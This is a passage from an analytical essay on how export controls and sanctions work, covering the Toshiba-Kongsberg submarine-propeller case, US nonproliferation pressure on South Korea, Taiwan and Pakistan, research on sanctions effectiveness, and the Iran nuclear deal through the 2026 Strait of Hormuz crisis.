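The Soviet Union found such a seller in Japan. A spy ring led by John Walker, a former US Navy submariner, had told Moscow that the Americans were tracking its submarines by their propeller noise. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached a small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba Corporation.

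In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines for $17.4 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes them as two storeys high and able to shape propellers 30 feet across. They cut metal along nine axes at once, so they could produce the smooth, complex curves of a quiet propeller blade. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls.

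CoCom's rules banned the sale of machine tools with three or more axes to the Soviet bloc. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a two-axis model to a civilian electricity utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg misled the Norwegian authorities in a similar way. No Japanese official noticed that a different machine had left the country. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for another $10.7 million. According to The Christian Science Monitor, an inquiry commissioned by Toshiba Corporation found that the subsidiary's top management had knowingly authorised the sales.

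Accounts of the discovery conflict. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager had demanded money in December 1985 to keep quiet, and had written to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from a series of clues.

According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA officer, the United States confronted Japan with intelligence in the first half of 1986, and Japan denied the allegations. The United States tried again in December, but Japan rejected the evidence based on information from Toshiba. In January 1987, the United States presented its case at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Norway began a serious investigation within weeks, while Japan denied the allegations again. Japan opened its own inquiry only after the American press began reporting the story, and then admitted the breach, six years after the first contract.

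### Who paid for the breach

Norway and Japan both punished their own companies long before Congress did. In late April 1987 Norway charged the sales manager of Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and announced that it was closing the subsidiary, and in June it proposed a new law with sentences of up to five years. In May Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trade with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year, a ban that King's College London values at more than $100 million, or 12% of the company's exports. In September Japan's parliament raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions for Violations* (1987) records Norway's response and the dates of Japan's.

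The US Congress wanted to go much further. At the end of June 1987 the Senate voted to shut both corporate groups out of the American market for at least two years. Toshiba Corporation's annual sales there were worth $2.3 billion by one estimate and $4 billion by another, so a single year's lost sales would have been at least 80 times the value of the two Soviet orders. Toshiba's chairman and its president both resigned the day after the vote, though the chairman denied that the vote was the reason.

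A ban on that scale would also have hurt Americans. Toshiba employed about 4,000 people in the United States, and Apple had no other source for one of its printers. IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Xerox and other large companies lobbied against the ban. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions too, arguing that they would invite retaliation and make allies less willing to cooperate on export controls.

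The law that Congress passed in August 1988 was far milder. According to the U.S. Code, it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading Company for three years. The parent companies lost US government contracts for the same period, with exceptions, but could still sell to everyone else. Norway had already closed Kongsberg Trading, so the ban on its imports had little effect. Congress also removed Toshiba products from military shops, except for microwave ovens made in the United States.

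Congress set a harsher rule for later violations that seriously helped the Soviet military. The text published by govinfo extends the sanctions to parent companies and affiliates, and allows the government to sue for the cost of restoring American military preparedness. Such a claim might have been very large in the Toshiba case, where one Pentagon official put the cost of countering the quieter submarines at $25–30 billion, although other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion.

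Japan changed its law almost a year before the American sanctions passed, so the sanctions themselves cannot explain the reform. The threat of losing the American market may well have contributed. Japan denied everything while the pressure was private and started to act when the press and Congress took up the case, but public exposure and the threat came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Norway acted before the Senate voted, and Kongsberg sold almost nothing in the United States apart from missiles for the US Navy. Embarrassment and the defence relationship with the United States were perhaps enough to make Norway, a small ally, act.

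Reluctance to punish an ally also affected how officials treated the evidence. In August 1987 the CIA found strong but inconclusive signs that Toshiba Corporation itself had been involved in illegal transfers of microelectronics. The Japanese government denied it. The CIA officer recalls that the administration pressed hardest for a revised assessment in March 1988, while it was fighting the sanctions bill. Officials who expect a penalty to damage an alliance have a motive to demand more proof of a breach.

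The companies faced a different calculation from their governments. Suppose Toshiba Machine had known in 1981 that its first contract, worth $17.4 million, could cost it $100 million in other exports, and that it earned the same margin on both. An immediate penalty would have deterred it if the chance of detection and punishment was at least 17%. If the penalty came six years later, the required chance rises to 33%, using the earlier discount factor of 0.9. The company had little reason to expect a chance that high when Washington was overlooking evasions and MITI wasn't checking the machines. It also had no reason to count the billions that the sale might cost Western navies.

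Threatening Japan or Norway could therefore change the companies' behaviour only if those governments then policed them better. MITI was an awkward choice to police exports because its main purpose was to promote trade, and in March 1988 The Christian Science Monitor's *Toshiba affair exposes flaw* reported American concern that it still dominated enforcement. Enforcement was weak in Europe too. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Norwegian prosecutors had two years to bring charges for such sales, and that limit expired about three months after they ordered the Kongsberg investigation. A proposed law would have extended it to ten years.

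## Nuclear programmes and the threat of sanctions

Toshiba Machine had little reason to expect a penalty, because Washington had overlooked evasions for years. With nuclear weapons, the US Congress tried to make the penalty clear in advance. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. In response, Congress passed laws in 1976 and 1977 that cut off most American aid to countries importing equipment for making bomb fuel, though the president could grant exceptions.

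A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium, made in an enrichment plant, or plutonium, extracted from used reactor fuel in a reprocessing plant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets members own both kinds of plant for peaceful purposes. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear sites. A country can therefore come close to building a bomb without breaking the treaty, and the American laws threatened a penalty at that earlier stage.

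### Why successful threats leave little trace

American sanctions have a poor record against nuclear programmes that are already under way. In his 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller counted 22 such cases and found that sanctions had succeeded in three (14%). Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) review the book, and Miller replies in the same collection.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the policy works despite this low rate. A government that depends heavily on the United States and believes the threat of sanctions does not start a programme, so the United States has nothing to punish. The governments that go ahead have little to lose, or want the bomb enough to accept the loss. Because of this selection effect, sanctions fall mainly on the countries least likely to give in.

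Suppose 20 governments could build a bomb. Twelve depend on the United States and do not try once it threatens sanctions. The other eight try, the United States sanctions them all, and one gives up. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of one in eight. If all 12 dependent governments would otherwise have tried, the policy stopped 13 programmes out of 20. If only four of them ever wanted a bomb, it stopped five out of 12, which is still far better than one in eight.

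Miller therefore has to show that dependent countries behaved differently once the threat became credible. He analysed data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, along with his own data set of American nonproliferation sanctions. In his book, a country depends on the United States through trade, economic and military aid, and American troops on its soil. After 1976, the more dependent countries were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This was still true when Miller accounted for NPT membership, which also lowered the likelihood of pursuing them. In his dissertation, Miller attributes most of the decline in new programmes to the threat of sanctions.

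Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. In his reply to the reviewers, Miller adds that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started one since the late 1970s, although several others have. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the United States had not had to sanction a partner government for seeking nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan held nuclear tests in 1998.

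Other measures against nuclear proliferation also took effect in the 1970s. The NPT entered into force in 1970, and by the middle of the decade the main exporters of nuclear technology were agreeing on common limits through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, points out that a statistical test for a break in 1970 would largely overlap with Miller's test for one in 1976. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, after the treaty took effect but before the sanctions laws. He also asks why export limits would have stopped only America's partners, since the Soviet Union also belonged to the suppliers' group.

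Miller's second reply is better because it explains which countries stopped as well as when. Still, about a dozen programmes is a very small sample for a statistical argument, and a few decisions made for local reasons could change the result. Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep the bomb from both their friends and their enemies. Bell (2023) likewise lists sanctions among several American tools, including cooperation with Moscow and influence over other countries' civilian nuclear energy.

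Miller's argument also explains why imposed sanctions occasionally work. A government may have misjudged how likely they were or how much they would hurt. With the earlier figures, a gain of 10 against permanent losses worth 18, a government that puts the chance of sanctions at 0.3 expects to lose 5.4, so it goes ahead. Once sanctions are imposed, it faces the full 18 and has reason to stop, provided that stopping ends them. Miller counts South Korea and Taiwan among the governments that misjudged, because both started their programmes before the American laws existed.

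### South Korea and the French plant

South Korean President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s. The Nixon administration had decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea, and Park doubted that the rest would stay. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) uses declassified American documents to trace what followed.

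Park's government arranged to buy a small reprocessing plant from France. Korean officials described the plant as a training laboratory, but American officials calculated that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The South Korean ambassador in Washington admitted that this point was "devastating".

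The United States learned of the programme gradually. In the summer of 1974, its embassy in Seoul picked up hints in conversations with officials. That autumn, a report for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977. A French diplomat then confirmed the negotiations over the plant. Buying equipment abroad exposed the programme because the seller knew about it and could tell others.

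Washington's economic threat concerned the financing of Kori II, South Korea's second American-built power reactor. According to a document published by the National Security Archive, the financing at stake was a $132 million loan from the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, and another $117 million in credits or guarantees. In 1975, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* described a plan to warn Seoul that the French plant could jeopardise the loan. Congress was already treating cancellation of the plant as a condition for lending, so the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, could present the penalty as beyond his control.

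South Korea would have lost less than the $249 million, because it might have borrowed elsewhere or bought another country's reactor. Kissinger's advisers worried that it would turn to France, but the other suppliers were helping Washington. Canada had made ratification of the NPT a condition of selling South Korea a reactor, and South Korea ratified in April 1975. A French official said that "there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales" and that France would accept cancellation if its company, Saint-Gobain, recovered its costs. These suppliers had little to lose by cooperating, unlike the European firms that Washington told to abandon the Siberian pipeline.

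Even so, South Korea refused in September 1975 and again later that autumn. Its officials asked why the United States objected to their plant while Japan was buying a much larger one from France. On 2 December Kissinger decided to increase the pressure and, if necessary, take the matter to Park himself. South Korea gave up the French plant in January 1976, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *The Secret History of South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program*.

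In addition to its threat over reactor finance, the United States was by then threatening to break the security alliance if South Korea persisted. Tens of thousands of American troops were still helping to defend South Korea against North Korea. South Korea had resisted the financial threat for months, which suggests that it was not enough on its own. It is hard to establish how much each threat contributed, because some records of the decisive meetings that winter were still classified in 2017.

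The security threat was also awkward to make, because Park wanted the bomb out of fear that the Americans would leave, and they were now telling him that they might. Lodal and Elliott observed that South Korea's basic reasons for wanting a weapon would remain even if the United States stopped the French sale. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, attributes American success with nervous allies to a combination of coercion and reassurance, which seems to describe this case more accurately than sanctions alone.

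South Korean officials offered to open the plant to American inspectors as well as those of the IAEA. Myron Kratzer, a State Department official, replied that Washington was concerned about a plutonium plant being "physically present" in South Korea, no matter how good the inspections were. If the plant existed, Park could expel the inspectors and have bomb material before any economic loss took effect. Preventing the purchase left inspectors with much less to detect, but it also required Washington to punish South Korea for something the NPT allowed.

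### Taiwan gives way twice

China's first nuclear test, in 1964, gave Taiwan a reason to want its own bomb. In the following years Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada and worked on ways to extract plutonium from the used fuel. In 1976 and 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan stop, and made this a condition of continued nuclear cooperation, including the supply of enriched uranium for the American-designed power reactors Taiwan was building. Taiwan promised to give up extracting plutonium and dismantled its laboratory.

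Taiwan later resumed the work in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, fled to the United States with evidence of the programme. He had been working for the CIA. The Reagan administration insisted that Taiwan end the programme, and Taiwan shut the research reactor within months.

Losing its supply of nuclear fuel would have hurt Taiwan far more than losing a loan, since its power reactors were generating about half its electricity by the mid-1980s. The Belfer Center argues more generally that countries with nuclear energy programmes are easier targets for intelligence agencies and suffer more from nuclear sanctions. It warns that this leverage shrinks as the American nuclear industry declines and customers buy from other suppliers.

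Taiwan's second attempt is a problem for Miller's account. By the 1980s the sanctions laws were in force and Taiwan had already experienced American pressure, so it was unlikely to be surprised. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, suggests that Taiwan may have believed the threats but expected the United States to abandon it anyway, or thought it could keep the work hidden. The second explanation fits the compliance condition, since even very large losses do not deter a government that expects to escape detection. Chang's information ended the secrecy, while Taiwan's dependence stayed the same.

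Taiwan, too, depended on the United States for security. Washington had withdrawn its troops from the island and ended their defence treaty by 1980, but it still sold Taiwan weapons and was its only plausible protector against China. A government in that position has to consider how a quarrel over reactor fuel might affect the rest of the relationship. Miller's measure of dependence likewise combines trade and aid with troops, so his results cannot show what economic losses would have achieved alone.

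### Pakistan and the exception

Pakistan started its programme in 1972, soon after India defeated it in a war and helped its eastern half become Bangladesh. India's 1974 nuclear test made the bomb seem even more necessary. Pakistan never joined the NPT. Like South Korea, it ordered a reprocessing plant from France, and the United States cut off aid in 1977. France eventually withdrew from the deal, and American aid resumed in 1978.

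But Pakistan had a second route to a bomb. The engineer A. Q. Khan had brought home designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, and Pakistan was buying parts for an enrichment plant from companies in several countries. The United States stopped aid again in April 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded neighbouring Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to a six-year, $3.2 billion aid package, and Congress waived the nuclear sanctions to allow it.

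Pakistan's government could reasonably conclude that the United States would not punish it while the war in Afghanistan lasted. The United States reimposed sanctions in 1990, the year after Soviet troops left, but by then Pakistan had the means to build a nuclear weapon, and it tested several in 1998.

Miller attributes the failure partly to Pakistan relying less on the United States than South Korea or Taiwan did. He also thinks that a larger reward, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked. Coe answers that rewards failed because Pakistan expected to get them whether or not it stopped. The events of the 1980s support Coe. Offering aid in return for restraint has little effect when the donor needs the recipient for something else.

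Jayita Sarkar's review argues from exemptions like this one that American policy remained case by case, whatever the law required, and that sanctions legislation mainly calmed critics in Congress. She cites, among other exceptions, the fuel that President Carter allowed India to receive after Congress tightened the rules again in 1978. Miller accepts the exceptions but maintains that policy changed a great deal. Before 1964 the United States rarely threatened anyone over nuclear weapons, and it considered helping France acquire them.

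Both can be right. Legislation made a penalty more likely, and a dependent ally could not count on an exemption, but it did not guarantee that a president who urgently needed the offender would impose the penalty. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, is more pessimistic than Miller. After comparing American efforts in South Korea and Pakistan with those in Iran and over West Germany's nuclear sales to Brazil, he judges optimism about America's ability to dissuade other countries "misplaced".

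### How selection distorts the general record

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the best-known record of economic sanctions. The 2007 edition covers 204 cases since the First World War, 34% of which they count as successes. They score each case by multiplying two ratings from 1 to 4, one for the outcome and one for how much sanctions contributed to it. A score of 9 or more counts as a success, so a partial concession (3) to which sanctions contributed substantially (3) is enough.

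In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined their earlier list of 115 cases and accepted only five of its 40 successes, which cuts the success rate to about 4%. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to military force, judged that the target had not really conceded in eight, removed six as ordinary trade disputes and found three impossible to decide. Pape was asking whether sanctions can replace war, which is a stricter test than whether they helped.

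Both counts have the defect Miller identified. Hufbauer and his co-authors include some threats that became public, but a threat made and obeyed in private leaves no case to count. The ability to impose sanctions is therefore more valuable than either figure implies. Pape's exclusion of trade disputes may add to the distortion, because governments that trade heavily with each other often settle such disputes before either carries out a threat.

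Drezner examined this possibility in 2003 with data on American economic disputes that included threats the United States never carried out. Many disputes ended at the threat stage, and targets conceded more in these than in disputes that led to sanctions. Other threats may not work as well, because governments tend to make threats when they expect to succeed and when the target can accept their demands. Governments also demand much less when they threaten a partner with a trade dispute than when they use threats to end a weapons programme.

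Nooruddin addressed selection in the early 2000s with a model of two linked equations, one predicting whether a government will impose sanctions and the other whether those sanctions will succeed. The model allows the unexplained parts of the two equations to be correlated. The correlation was negative, so the unmeasured conditions that lead to sanctions also make them less likely to work. The target's determination would produce this pattern, because a determined government ignores the threat and then the penalty, and researchers have no good way to measure its determination beforehand.

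In the late 1990s Drezner found that adversaries concede less than allies when threatened with sanctions. A government that expects more conflict with the country threatening it worries that any concession will strengthen an opponent and invite further demands. An ally worries less about this and concentrates on what it would lose. Countries are nevertheless quicker to sanction adversaries, even though sanctions achieve less against them, because they welcome an adversary's losses but share some of an ally's.

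Selection may exaggerate this gap. Coercing an ally damages a valuable relationship, so a government is likely to do it only when it cares a great deal about the issue or is confident of success, whereas it may sanction an adversary simply to show disapproval. Even so, the two clearest successes in Miller's study involved governments that relied on American protection and would not have expected the United States to use their concessions against them in a later war. Rivals cannot assume that about each other, so an agreement between them would need the threat of larger economic losses to secure the same compliance.

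More recent data offer little sign that sanctions are becoming more effective. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers sanctions imposed between 1950 and 2016. The success rate of these sanctions rose until 1995 and then fell. Sanctions may have lost some of their force, or governments may have started to use them against more stubborn targets and for more ambitious goals, but the trend alone does not show which.

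For a threat to work, complying must also leave the target better off. Miller (2019) argues that the United States weakens its position when it fails to deliver promised relief, a problem that became acute with Iran. He recommends using government export credits and clearer legal rules to restore trade quickly after a deal. The United States may also have to lift sanctions it imposed over other disputes, because a government gains little from giving up its nuclear programme if it remains under sanctions.

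## The Iran nuclear deal and the return of sanctions

Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, Iran did not rely on American protection, and after decades of hostility it traded very little with the United States. Washington could hurt it only by getting other countries to stop buying its oil. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and UN sanctions followed (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). More damaging measures came in 2012, when Europe stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to little more than 1 million.

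In July 2015 Iran agreed to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and close inspection. In return, the others promised to lift the sanctions they had imposed over its nuclear programme.

### What each side gave up

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant uses centrifuges to remove the other atoms. If it loses none of the seven, it has to remove about 809 of the thousand to reach 3.67% uranium-235, a level suited to power reactors. Reaching 20% means removing 965, reaching 60% means removing 988, and reaching 90%, the usual grade for weapons, means removing 992. A country with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium has therefore done most of the enrichment work for a bomb.

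The deal barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67% for 15 years and limited it to 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment for ten years, according to NIAC, an American advocacy group. Iran could stockpile no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. That amount contains about 203 kg of uranium. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

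IAEA inspectors monitored the enrichment plants, the workshops that made centrifuge parts and the mills that processed uranium ore. Iran would have needed secret versions of all three to cheat on a large scale. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency had certified by January 2016 that Iran had eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges. The sanctions were then lifted, and by early 2018 Iran was again exporting about 2.5 million barrels of oil a day.

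### How snapback got round the veto

Western governments had spent years assembling the UN sanctions and expected Russia or China to veto any attempt to restore them. They therefore insisted on snapback, the automatic return of suspended sanctions if a party breaks the deal. The Security Council wrote it into Resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously, as the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference site, quotes the relevant paragraphs. The procedure had four steps:

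1. A party to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". It needs no finding by inspectors and no support from another party.
2. Council members have ten days to propose a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If none of them does, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on it within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution does not pass, all the old UN sanctions return once the 30 days are over.

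A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Normally, a country with an ally among the five can count on a veto to block sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, the vote was on continuing Iran's sanctions relief, so a Russian or Chinese veto would have brought the sanctions back. The United States, Britain and France could each restore the sanctions alone by filing a complaint and then vetoing the resolution to continue the relief.

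This made the penalty more credible, but the procedure restored either every old sanction or none, so it was poorly suited to a small breach. Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments. A government that used snapback would therefore probably lose whatever limits and inspections were still in place.

### The American exit

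President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, except that its stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, had twice briefly exceeded the limit by less than 1%. According to Wasil and colleagues, the administration objected that the deal did not restrict Iran's nuclear programme enough and did not cover ballistic missiles or Iran's part in regional conflicts. Better inspection could not have settled these complaints, because they concerned the deal's terms, not Iran's compliance.

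The United States then reimposed its secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreign firms that trade with the target country. The French oil company Total had spent less than €40 million on a large Iranian gas project. In May 2018 it said that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing and that it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. It left Iran, as did the carmaker Peugeot, the shipping line Maersk and many others. By late 2019 Iran was selling less than 0.5 million barrels of oil a day. At $65 a barrel, the 2 million barrels a day it had lost were worth about $47 billion a year.

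The European Union forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, but it could not make them invest in Iran. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a payment channel designed so that no money had to cross Iran's border. An Italian importer of Iranian pistachios, for example, could pay a German company that had sold medicine to Iran, while the Iranian buyer of the medicine paid the pistachio grower. The arrangement required roughly equal trade in both directions, and Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil, which was most of what Iran had to sell. The channel was also limited in practice to food and medicine. It completed one transaction, in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

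Breaking the deal would have been very costly for Iran, but it cost the United States little because most American trade with Iran had remained illegal while the deal was in force. Boeing was probably the American company that lost the most, with Iranian aircraft orders worth about $20 billion at list prices. Snapback applied only to Iran, and the resolution contained no equivalent penalty for a country that withdrew its sanctions relief.

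The Europeans wanted to keep the deal but could not credibly threaten to punish Washington. In 2017 the European Union traded about €21 billion in goods with Iran and about €630 billion with the United States. Iran's only strong response was to rebuild its nuclear programme.

### Iran's response in stages

Iran kept to the limits for another year while it waited for the Europeans to make up some of its losses. In May 2019 it announced that it would start exceeding them in steps, which it said it would reverse if it got its oil and banking business back. It passed the stockpile limit that July and began enriching to 4.5% a few days later. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% in April, just after an explosion at its main enrichment plant that it blamed on Israel. The stockpile figures below come from the IAEA and count only the mass of the uranium. The later oil figures are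 estimates, because Iran hides many of its shipments.

| Date | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium | Oil exports (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015, before the limits | 5% | about 10,000 kg | about 1.1 |
| Early 2018, deal in force | 3.67% | under 203 kg | about 2.5 |
| November 2019 | 4.5% | 372 kg | under 0.5 |
| November 2020 | 4.5% | 2,443 kg | about 0.5 |
| June 2025, before the air strikes | 60% | 9,875 kg | about 1.6 |

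Iran was already losing tens of billions of dollars a year while it was still complying with every limit in the nuclear deal, so breaking those limits added little to its losses. UN sanctions could still return, but with American sanctions already in force, they would do much less additional damage than they would have done to a recovering economy.

Oil exports recovered as the programme grew. China bought most of the oil, at a discount, and much of it went to small private refineries. Unlike Total, these refineries had little American business to lose, so the threat that had driven out the European companies affected them much less.

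The Biden administration tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022. Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under the next president. American negotiators replied that no president could bind a successor, since the deal was a political commitment that Congress had never ratified. The talks also failed for other reasons, including an IAEA investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites, but Iran had good reason to doubt any promise of lasting sanctions relief.

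### The case for leaving

Defenders of the withdrawal mainly object to the deal's expiry dates. The Luxembourg Forum's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* lists restrictions that would end in stages from 2024 to 2041 and a few that would last indefinitely. Mark Dubowitz of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank critical of the deal, argued that Iran could keep every promise and still end up close to having a bomb, with an industrial enrichment programme and a stronger economy.

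By then the threat of sanctions might also have weakened. If European companies had spent ten years investing in Iran, their governments would have hesitated to use snapback because it would hurt those companies. Snapback was due to expire in October 2025 anyway. On this reasoning, the United States did better to apply pressure in 2018, when Iran was vulnerable and its programme was small.

The deal's expiry dates were a weakness, but its cap on enrichment would have lasted until 2031. After the United States left the deal, Iran was enriching to 60% by April 2021, so leaving brought forward the danger it was supposed to prevent. The sanctions did enormous economic damage but produced no new limits on enrichment, missiles or Iran's allies in the region.

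Supporters of the withdrawal answer that Iran made its most serious advances after Trump lost the 2020 election, when it expected less pressure. The timing partly supports them, since enrichment to 20% and 60% began in 2021. However, the stockpile was already 12 times the permitted size in November 2020, after two years of the harshest sanctions. Nobody can know whether Iran would have built up its programme after 2031, but the United States could have left the deal then, after several more years of inspections.

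### Snapback in use

The United States itself tried to use snapback in 2020. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 gave it a fixed right to do so, and that it had not lost this right by leaving the nuclear deal because the deal was non-binding. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed and the Council took no action, which shows that even an automatic penalty requires agreement on who may trigger it.

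Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, mainly to save the agreement, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council. They did not go further for more than five years. Using snapback risked ending the remaining inspections, and Iran had threatened to leave the NPT if they used it.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The Europeans triggered snapback on 28 August, seven weeks before the power to do so expired. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. A letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) objected that the deal's earlier dispute steps had to come first. Only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. On 26 September the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal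 for a six-month delay (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025), and the sanctions returned the next evening.

The snapback procedure worked as intended, and no veto could stop it, but it did not restore inspections or limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Russia and China refused to recognise the returned sanctions, and China went on buying Iranian oil. By the time the Europeans used their strongest economic threat, American sanctions had already ended most of Iran's legal trade and air strikes had wrecked its main enrichment plants, so Iran had much less to gain by giving way.

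### The Strait of Hormuz

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between Iran and Oman that connects the Persian Gulf to the open sea. In 2025 about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade and 19% of its liquefied natural gas passed through the strait (Congressional Research Service, *The Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Oil prices rose by 50% between February and May. The United States pays the world price for oil even though it is the largest producer (Brookings, *From chokepoint to crisis*, 2026).

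Iran now had a way to hurt the United States economically, which it had lacked in 2018. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Strait of Hormuz*, Iran threatened to close the strait in April 2019, when Washington stopped letting countries buy Iranian oil without penalty. Iran did not close it then. Doing so would probably have started a war, but by March 2026 the war had already begun, so Iran risked much less by carrying out the threat.

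The closure differed from an ordinary trade restriction because Iran enforced it with missiles, drones and mines, and much of the cost fell on Asian countries that had taken no part in the fighting. Iran suffered too. In April the US Navy began blockading its ports, so each side was cutting off trade that the other needed.

These losses helped produce a memorandum, signed on 17 June, in which Iran agreed to let ships through and the United States agreed to lift its blockade. According to Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), the two sides also planned 60 days of nuclear talks, during which Iran could sell oil. Four days after the signing, the US Treasury issued the broadest permit for Iranian oil since the oil sanctions began. It revoked the permit on 7 July, after Iran attacked more ships.

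This agreement lasted only three weeks, even though neither side could hide a breach and both could punish one within days. The two sides disagreed about what they had promised. Iran had undertaken to "make arrangements using its best efforts" for safe passage, and its leaders took this to mean that they had a right to run the strait. The United States helped ships use a route through Omani waters, and Iran attacked some of those ships. Iran also accused the United States of failing to meet its own obligations. Both governments could retaliate quickly, but retaliation could not settle which of them had broken the agreement first.

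Fighting and both blockades resumed in July. By 2 December the International Maritime Organization had confirmed at least 150 incidents involving commercial ships, and only 107 vessels crossed the strait in the last full week of November, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Why are attacks intensifying in the Strait of Hormuz and what’s next?* (2026). Exporters were already finding routes around the strait. Saudi Arabia can send about 7 million barrels a day to the Red Sea by pipeline. The shipping-data firm Kpler estimated that the Middle East's total oil exports in mid-October were slightly above their pre-war level, though shipping remained expensive. Each new route weakens Iran's threat, although its missiles can also reach pipelines and ports.

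Iran's nuclear programme had meanwhile become much harder to monitor. In November 2026, Liechtenstein (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, that inspectors had not visited any of the bombed sites since June 2025. They could not verify what had happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA also did not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran refused to discuss inspections while it was under threat of attack. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

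In late November, Qatar was trying to restart peace talks, according to Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026). Iran had set seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, including an end to sanctions and an American guarantee to stop attacking. On 6 December, *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington’s biggest dilemma* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, questioned whether Washington would honour another agreement. American negotiators had been unable to reassure Iran on that point in 2022. The United States had bombed Iran in 2025 and repeatedly in 2026, and had withdrawn an oil permit after 16 days.

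## Russian gas, Taiwanese chips and the restraint of war

Russia's gas sales to Europe and Taiwan's chip sales to China can show whether the prospect of losses on both sides restrains a government over something it regards as vital, although neither is a technology agreement. Russia and Europe both had a great deal to lose in 2022, as China and Taiwan do now. By contrast, the United States had almost no trade with Iran to lose when it left the Iran deal.

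### Europe's gas and Russia's income

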